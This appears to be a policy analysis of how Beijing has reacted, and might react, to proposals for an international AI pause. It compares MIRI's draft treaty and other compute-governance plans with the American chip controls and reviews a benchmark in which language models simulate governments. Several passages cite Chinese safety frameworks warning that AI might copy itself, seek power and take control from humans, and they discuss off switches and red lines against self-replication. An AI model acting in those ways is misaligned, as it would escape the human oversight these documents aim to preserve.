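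Guo was answering Amodei, because a reporter asked him about the essay at the foreign ministry's briefing on Monday. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and served nobody's interests. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) gives a longer version of his answer, in which he first said that AI matters to the well-being of all humanity and that all parties should promote its open and inclusive development.

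Guo's answer was mild, given that Amodei had just proposed slowing China down. In the reported versions, Guo did not mention chips, accuse anyone of suppression or threaten a countermeasure. He had been much harsher in January 2025 about the Biden administration's worldwide limits on AI exports. He may have been gentler this time because Amodei holds no office, or because Xi was due in Washington ten days later. Guo neither accepted nor rejected the idea that AI is moving too fast, which left Beijing free to do either later.

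### The commerce ministry and "technological hegemony"

Some accounts include a harsher official reply. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), an article on the news site The Next Web, reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". KPBS reported that the ministry was responding instead to American claims about distillation.

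The ministry's text shows that KPBS is right. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese AI companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. When a reporter asked about the accusation the next day, the ministry called the advisory further clear evidence that Washington is pursuing technological hegemony (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported the remark the same day, and MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026) followed on 10 September. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, three days after the ministry's answer.

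The ministry might have repeated the phrase later in response to the essay, but Stan's quotation matches the earlier statement so closely that she most likely attached it to the wrong event. This matters because the article then claims that the ministry treated "a chief executive's personal blog post as though it were White House policy". If the ministry's remark was not about the essay, Guo is the only official known to have answered the essay directly.

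The ministry was also repeating itself by September. The dispute began with Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July. American officials said Moonshot had distilled leading American models to build it, and they threatened to investigate Chinese companies. The ministry first answered the accusation on 27 July, saying that Washington was politicising and weaponising trade and technology (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026).

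The September statement still helps predict how Beijing would respond to a pause, because in it the ministry objects to one country holding the computing power that everyone else needs. It accuses the United States of seeking a "monopoly on computing power" (算力垄断) and says the US aim is for only America to win. Most of the ministry's earlier complaints about chip controls concerned lost trade and broken supply chains. A coalition could use chips to enforce a pause only if it held the computing power that everyone else needs.

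The ministry warned that China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to *eya* (遏压) Chinese AI companies. The verb joins the first character of containment (遏制) to the second character of suppression (打压). The newsletter Sinocism translates it as "contain and suppress", while Xinhua's English report has only "suppress". So the ministry sometimes partly makes the containment charge in Chinese when its official English version does not. But the warning was about individual companies, so it remains closer to the narrower complaint.

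It was more conciliatory at the end. It said that AI was at a stage of "recurring risks", that both governments should face these responsibly, and that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions" as equals.

### The editorials and the analysts

China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, accused three American executives of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance after Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Amodei's call for an AI slowdown. Its editorial, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*, said the proposed coordination sounded like "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and that a global framework without China was "not quite global".

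This is mainly a complaint about procedure, which a coalition could address by inviting China in before writing the rules. The editorial also said that China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and it welcomed the planned talks on AI safety. But China Daily writes for foreigners and is expected to sound reasonable to them.

The Global Times editorial made the broader charge that the essay only appeared to be about global safety and was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The Next Web's headline attributed that phrase to "Beijing", although it came from the least authoritative outlet in the ranking of Chinese sources.

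Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reported 12 mentions of China in Amodei's essay. The newspaper also interviewed several analysts, of whom the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang made the best argument. He said in the same article that Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that pacing AI would eventually need Chinese cooperation while asking for restrictions on chips, computing power and models to widen America's lead.

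Strictly speaking, Amodei's position isn't contradictory. Governments have often pressured rivals to get them to negotiate, and the United States had some success with this in 1991, when it withheld computers from China over missile sales. But pressure works as an incentive only if it stops when the other side agrees. Xiang was right that China could expect the pressure to continue after it had agreed to cooperate, because Amodei also wanted the lead for its own sake.

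Others pointed to financial motives. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, said that cheap Chinese open-source models were threatening Anthropic's business and that Amodei wanted to protect it. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI sound more dangerous than it is. He argued that once people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, they treat an AI company as "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Liu still thought the long-term risks deserved to be taken seriously.

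Some Americans shared this suspicion. The Global Times report quoted the American investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, and an article in The Atlantic that described similar doubts. Anthropic was preparing for a possible stock market listing at the time. If governments proposed a pause, it would be less open to this objection, although critics could still ask which companies had lobbied for it.

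Two days later the same newspaper went further, with an article by Qi that presented American support for a slowdown and American opposition to it as two versions of the same plan to contain China. Washington had by then rejected a slowdown, and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had said a moratorium would mean losing the advantage over China. Ma Jihua, another telecoms analyst, told Qi that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

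If calling for a slowdown and refusing one both count as containment, no American position could be evidence against the charge. The primacy argument about chip controls has the same weakness. Ma's prediction is more useful because a coalition could prove it wrong by letting outsiders check that its own companies had stopped.

Ma also said that people who are ahead but finding it harder to stay there want everyone else to slow down. Qi supports this by citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. The figure does not necessarily mean that China is about to overtake the United States, but leaders who believed it was would have a good reason to refuse a pause, even if they trusted the people proposing it.

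### Why September was only a partial test

Amodei had no power to bind anyone except his own company. Nobody had invited Chinese officials to join his plan, so they could criticise it freely without deciding whether to take part. A real offer from several governments would have required much more thought. Their criticism is therefore a fairly good guide to what they would first say about a pause, but not to what they would eventually do.

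The essay also combined a slowdown with the denial of chips, so we can't tell which of the two would have bothered the Chinese critics on its own. Their reported replies suggest that the chip restrictions and the talk of an American lead bothered them more than the slowdown did. Xiang objected to the restrictions, China Daily to the guest list and Xiao to the commercial advantage. None of them argued that slowing AI down would be a mistake. But critics usually attack the weakest part of a proposal first, so they may also have disliked the slowdown without saying so.

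A proposal to slow AI without restricting the chip trade would be a clearer test of China's attitude to a slowdown. There is some reason to doubt that China would accept one, since it denounced the 1963 nuclear test ban even though the treaty took nothing away from countries that stayed out.

On 14 September, the same day Beijing criticised the proposal, President Trump attacked the calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. According to Kumari, he also said that "whoever wins AI wins". China couldn't have joined an American pause that week because the American government did not want one. Trump's opposition also made it easy for Guo to respond mildly. If the White House had adopted the plan, someone more senior might well have replied with a threat.

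### Official Chinese worries about losing control

On the Monday that Guo complained of fearmongering, Chinese regulators raised one of Amodei's main fears in an updated safety framework. The Standardisation Administration of China wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that had summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. According to The Straits Times, the drafters said AI was showing a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", and that the possibility that it might develop beyond what humans can anticipate and control "demands attention and vigilance".

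The timing was almost certainly a coincidence, because China published the first two versions of the framework during an annual cybersecurity week, on 9 September 2024 and 15 September 2025. The concern had already appeared in the 2024 version, which said that a future AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans.

Chinese regulators included the risk of runaway AI in a domestic safety document for the third year in a row, which is better evidence of real worry than anything a spokesperson said about Amodei. The regulators were writing mainly for Chinese developers and had little to gain from inventing a danger that makes their own industry look risky. If Chinese officials thought talk of runaway AI was only an American marketing trick, they would have had no reason to include it.

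China is still a long way from accepting a limit on AI. "Attention and vigilance" doesn't commit anyone to train a smaller model, and a standards body has no power to order China's AI companies to stop. Officials can believe that AI might escape human control and also that the safest course is for China to have the best AI if it does. Amodei's position is fairly similar, except that he wants the United States to have the best AI.

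Other Chinese officials have raised human control when criticising the United States. In March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang replied that humans must keep control of all relevant weapon systems to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He may have meant it, but the answer was also a convenient way to criticise a rival's military.

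Xi has made one narrow commitment to limit AI. When he met President Biden in Lima in November 2024, the two agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the same meeting, Xi called China's right to development a red line. He evidently saw no conflict between accepting a limit on what AI may do and refusing to let another country limit how far China develops it. The agreement also didn't require either side to change its plans, since neither was planning to give AI control of that decision.

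### The channel for AI incidents

Before Amodei wrote his essay, Xi and Trump had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as the commerce ministry mentioned on 9 September. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, told NDTV that he had taken part in AI talks with China two years earlier. He added that leaders in both countries had to weigh AI against other issues, such as rare earths and the war in Iran.

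After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Axios reported that the Americans named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The American name suggests talks about systems far beyond today's, while the Chinese name is broad enough to cover almost anything, including complaints about chips.

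The channel lets a government that has lost control of a swarm of agents warn the other one, but it doesn't limit what either government can train. Still, Beijing agreed to it while the United States was withholding its best chips, and less than two weeks after Guo had accused people of fearmongering. So Chinese leaders will cooperate on AI safety during a dispute over chips, at least when the cooperation is useful to them and binds both sides equally. This partly answers Lee's question about what cooperation could look like. The two governments could exchange warnings and share information, which requires much less trust than a cap on training.

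Amodei welcomed the channel in a footnote to his November essay but did not change his view on export controls. The US government tightened the controls that same month.

China's negotiators would probably resist turning the dialogue into talks about a pause. They have said for years that global rules should be made at the United Nations, and a bargain between the two strongest AI powers would seem inconsistent with China's promises to poorer countries. But Beijing has usually been willing to settle important matters directly with Washington when it could do so as an equal.

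### Chinese scientists who support limits

Some Chinese scientists have gone beyond warnings and supported a pause. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the open letter of March 2023. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not do so quickly. Amodei, the American executive whom Global Times accused of wanting to stop others, now says that pause made little sense at the time because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. Zeng was therefore more willing than Amodei to support that pause.

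In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The scientists also wanted governments to register training runs above a certain amount of computing power. The signatories included Andrew Yao, the best-known computer scientist in China, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent Western scientists warning about AI.

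The scientists' proposals overlap considerably with what a coalition would need. A government that registers large training runs knows who is training what, and could use the register to enforce a cap. But they expected each country to do this at home. They did not ask a group of countries to enforce the red lines on others by withholding chips, and we can infer little from their support for limits about whether they would accept that.

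None of these signatories can commit the Chinese government, and they may be more worried than most of their colleagues, but they have access to influential people. Xue Lan, one of them, has chaired an expert committee that advises the government on AI governance. He has also headed the Tsinghua institute where Xiao Qian is vice dean. Xiao criticised Amodei's plan as a way of protecting Anthropic from Chinese competition, while Xue had signed up to a ban on AI that improves itself without human approval. A person can consistently hold both views, and a coalition seeking Chinese support would benefit from talking to people who do.

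## How pause proposals compare with the measures Beijing has condemned

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the most detailed published plan for an AI pause, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all intellectual tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. The plan proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building it. China would have a veto over almost every decision, but countries outside the coalition would be treated more harshly than the American chip controls have treated China. How Beijing would see such a pause therefore depends heavily on whether China is a member.

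### What a country outside would face

The MIRI draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and either side can refuse. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, four times the draft's upper limit.

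Members could buy AI chips from one another fairly freely, but they would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to outsiders. They would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process. The 28-nanometre process is more than a decade old, and the rule would cover much ordinary electronics, which the Biden administration mostly chose not to restrict. Outsiders could still rent supervised computing power in member countries, though Scher and colleagues say members could stop that too.

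The draft also allows members to use force, which none of the American chip controls threatens. If a member has credible evidence that another country is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage the work with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. The member should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. Under the draft, anyone who trains above the limit without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. If China did not join and one of its companies trained another model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the company's data centre could in principle become a military target.

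To join, a country would have to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would have 120 days to move them into continuously monitored facilities. If another member suspected it of hiding chips, it would have to let inspectors into the suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the United States and China would both have to approve each of these inspections, so China could block any surprise inspection of itself. That is more protection than it won in the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996.

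The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions could end once researchers have a several-year record of solving the problem of controlling AI and experts agree that the methods work. They also want strong safeguards against misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI from then on. They think this could take decades. A country could leave after giving a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

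*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which is closer to a set of tools than a treaty. A training run that crossed a computing threshold would trigger it, and the paper mentions 10^25 operations as a figure regulators often propose. Export controls and production quotas would limit the supply of chips. Some chips would stop working after a set number of operations, while registries and audits would track the rest. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the rules to bind every country, whether or not it has joined an agreement. They call the pause temporary, but they expect experts to revise the threshold, mostly downward, as developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

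An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), leaves more of the terms open. It proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt AI development, before they decide whether to use it. A halt would begin when governments had the political will and last until developers could justify resuming. The paper lists about 400 questions for further research, including how to win other countries' support and which chips to monitor during a halt.

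Barnett and Scher contrast the halt with a "US National Project", in which Washington races ahead and tries to gain unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of war as high under the national project and low under a halt. But both plans would benefit from knowing where the world's chips are and being able to withhold them. If Washington started building an Off Switch, Chinese officials would have trouble telling which plan it was for.

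None of these proposals would put middle powers in charge, although some middle powers could try to enforce a pause themselves. Scher and colleagues point out that ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that two or three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips need. The governments that host these suppliers could block sales to any country whose companies trained AI above a set limit, and resume them once the country stopped and admitted inspectors. The United States would then lose supplies on the same terms as China, so Beijing would find it much harder to call the policy containment. But Washington has a lot of influence over these governments. Chinese experts already blame it for Dutch chip controls, and they would probably suspect its involvement here too unless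 American companies visibly lost access to chips.

### Which clauses share the features Beijing objects to

Beijing has objected to measures that other countries wrote without China, aimed at China, extended to third countries, justified by security and left without an end date. The table shows which of these features each measure or proposed clause has. The first row covers the American controls since October 2022, the next five come from the MIRI draft, and the last comes from the Pause Button paper.

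| Clause | Written without China? | Aimed at China? | Binds third countries? | Justified by security? | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on training | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No AI chips for outsiders | No | Only if it stays out | Yes | Yes | Until the country joins |
| US and Chinese vetoes over sales of chipmaking machines | No | In effect | Yes, including sellers | Yes | Yes |
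| Limits on chip research | No | In effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Force against violators | No | Only if it stays out or cheats | Yes | Yes | Until the threat ends |
| Export controls and production quotas | Undecided | Not by name | Yes | Yes | Meant to be temporary |

The second column assumes that the United States and China negotiate the agreement, as Scher and colleagues intend. If a coalition adopted the same clauses without China, every "No" in that column would become "Yes", and the ban on chips for outsiders would look very much like the American controls.

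Two of the draft's clauses could hurt China even if it were a founding member. One requires American and Chinese consent for every sale of chipmaking machines, so Washington could keep blocking the machines that China cannot buy now. The other restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Scher and colleagues are sensibly cautious, because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Both rules apply to everyone, but they would stop chip factories from improving while China's are still behind Taiwan's. China would give up much of its policy of self-reliance in return for a promise of supply from abroad.

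Taiwan poses another problem. The draft suggests that Taiwan could follow the rules without signing, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a coalition without China would depend even more on Taiwan's chip factories to enforce the pause, and Taiwan is the one subject on which Xi Jinping still publicly warns Washington.

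The proposals also use language that confirms Beijing's suspicions. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they chose their mechanisms because each one "targets a chokepoint" in the chip supply chain. They mean a convenient place to apply a rule, while Chinese officials use the word to mean a weakness. Scher and colleagues cite the American chip controls as a precedent, along with CoCom, the Cold War committee through which Western countries withheld technology from the Communist bloc. They do so only to show that such embargoes are politically feasible, but China was one of CoCom's targets, and its officials would probably not find the comparison reassuring.

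Some supporters see the existing controls as the start of a pause regime. Ansari quotes Belfield, a researcher on international AI agreements, who calls them "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". The MIRI draft lists preparations governments could begin today, including keeping advanced chip supply chains within "a small group of countries" and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. If governments took this advice, China would face several more years of restrictions before anyone offered it a seat on the council.

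### One training run under three designs

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, ten times as many as DeepSeek-R1 needed. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 10,000 of them would finish the company's training run in about seven weeks. The company tries to buy that many chips, and a coalition refuses to sell them. The next table shows which of Beijing's usual phrases would fit the refusal.

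| Chinese phrase | Members keep training | Members stop too | US and China agree first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Fits | Fits less well | No longer fits |
| Encirclement | Fits | Fits | No longer fits |
| Suppression | Fits | Fits less well | No longer fits |
| Chokepoint | Fits | Fits | Still fits for machines |
| Overstretching national security | Fits | Fits less well | No longer fits |
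| Long-arm jurisdiction | Fits | Fits | Other countries could say it of China |
| Right to development | Fits | Fits | Other countries could say it of China |

In the first design, American companies continue runs of the same size, and the foreign ministry could reuse its statement of November 2026 almost unchanged. Amodei's plan would have much the same effect on the Chinese company, although he wants American companies to go more slowly. Belfield's plan could also have this result. It would combine a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a frontier AI partnership between the United States and its allies. If China stayed out of the agreement, it would be denied chips while the partnership kept developing frontier AI.

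In the second design, the members also stop their own training, so it would be hard to accuse them of holding back only Chinese companies or inventing a danger to win the race. They would give up money and progress, and outsiders could check that they had stopped. But the MIRI draft would let them keep running their existing models, so Beijing could still complain that the pause locks in their lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Withholding chips would delay that. The coalition would also still be telling a country that had not agreed to the pause how far it could develop.

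In the third design, the United States and China first agree on the limit and then refuse chips to anyone who exceeds it, including this company. China could not call this encirclement, because it would be one of the two countries in charge and would have accepted the safety argument. It has also backed restrictions on another country before, when it voted for the sanctions on North Korea. Its difficulty would be with poorer countries, to which it has promised equal rights to develop AI. Brazil or Indonesia could complain about an exclusive group in almost the same words as China's own AI governance initiative. Beijing might respond by offering them generous access to existing models and supervised chips, which the draft already offers to countries that join.

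If China later left the third design, it would also lose its protection. It would have to surrender its large clusters and advanced chipmaking machines, and would then face the same embargo as any other outsider. A Chinese negotiator would therefore need to consider how the second design would treat China before agreeing to the third.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Beijing might respond differently to a pause than to chip controls, even if the clauses look the same, because a pause would address a different danger. Washington has mostly justified the controls by pointing to China's army, a worry no Chinese official could be expected to share. Runaway AI would threaten China too, and Chinese regulators already worry about it. China has also accepted limits on its weapons when it thought it had enough of them. Both points favor the third design most, because it would give China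 a say in where the limit was and how members checked it.

On the other hand, the coalition would probably use the same chokepoints as the chip controls. A Chinese company would still be refused the same Nvidia chips, quite possibly by the same office in Washington. To believe that the reason had changed, the Chinese government would have to trust US officials who had given it a different reason for years.

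China would also have to trust the United States not to abandon the pause. The United States introduced reporting rules for large training runs in October 2023 and revoked them in January 2025, as Ansari recounts. In 2019 it left a nuclear missile treaty with Russia that was meant to last indefinitely, citing Russian violations. If China stopped training and a new American president then resumed it in the United States, China would have lost time it could not recover. The MIRI draft would require the United States to give up its own chips before leaving, but it is hard to see who could enforce that.

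Scher and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to let each country permanently switch off the other's chip clusters. This would give China some power over the United States, which it lacks under the chip controls. But given Beijing's suspicions about the H20, it would be difficult to persuade Beijing to install an American off switch, even in exchange for a Chinese one on American clusters.

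Beijing seems more likely to see the first two designs as hostile. Fear of runaway AI could make it want a pause, but would give it no particular reason to trust the countries withholding chips from it.

### A simulation of the 2022 controls

A few researchers have tried to predict such reactions by having language models play governments. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can forecast the effects of a policy, and uses the American chip controls of October 2022 as a case study. The case study has 13 simulated actors, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers, TSMC and the European Union. Each had a record of its real counterpart's behaviour, goals and red lines. The actors argued for ten rounds and hardly ever changed their positions.

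The simulated Chinese government wanted the controls to stay because it saw containment as a reason to become self-reliant. Some Chinese scholars agree that the controls help China, but the real government has opposed them from the start, so the simulation was wrong about Beijing's public position.

In another version, the actors could propose joint projects, and none of the 77 coalitions they formed included both an American and a Chinese actor. Chinese actors pooled their money in projects such as a $50 billion chip fund, while American actors planned secure supply chains with their allies. When Le and colleagues told each actor to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had both American and Chinese members. Some of the deals resembled parts of a managed pause, including a class of weaker chips that both sides could verify and an exchange of computing power for safety commitments. Neither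 side traded away access to the most advanced chips.

Le and colleagues attribute the jump from none to 37 to the instruction. We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how likely the two governments are to cooperate, but it may help negotiators find deals to consider.

Le and colleagues also ran the case study on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, whose training data runs to about 2024, well after the controls came out, so the simulated actors could draw on what had happened instead of predicting it. In one exchange, the simulated American government proposed restricting the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed only in response to the October 2022 rules. In the wider benchmark, a single model that was given everything at once was also better than separate actors at predicting whom a policy would help or harm, scoring 0.77 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

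A more basic problem is that a language model's information about the Chinese government comes mostly from public text, which includes ministry statements and newspaper commentary but not the minutes of Xi's meetings. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their records capture public behaviour better than private negotiation. If a model playing Beijing condemned a pause as containment, it might only be repeating what Beijing has said about chips, so its answer would add very little to the statements themselves. Former Chinese officials playing the same game would know something that the public record leaves out, although they might not feel free to reveal it.
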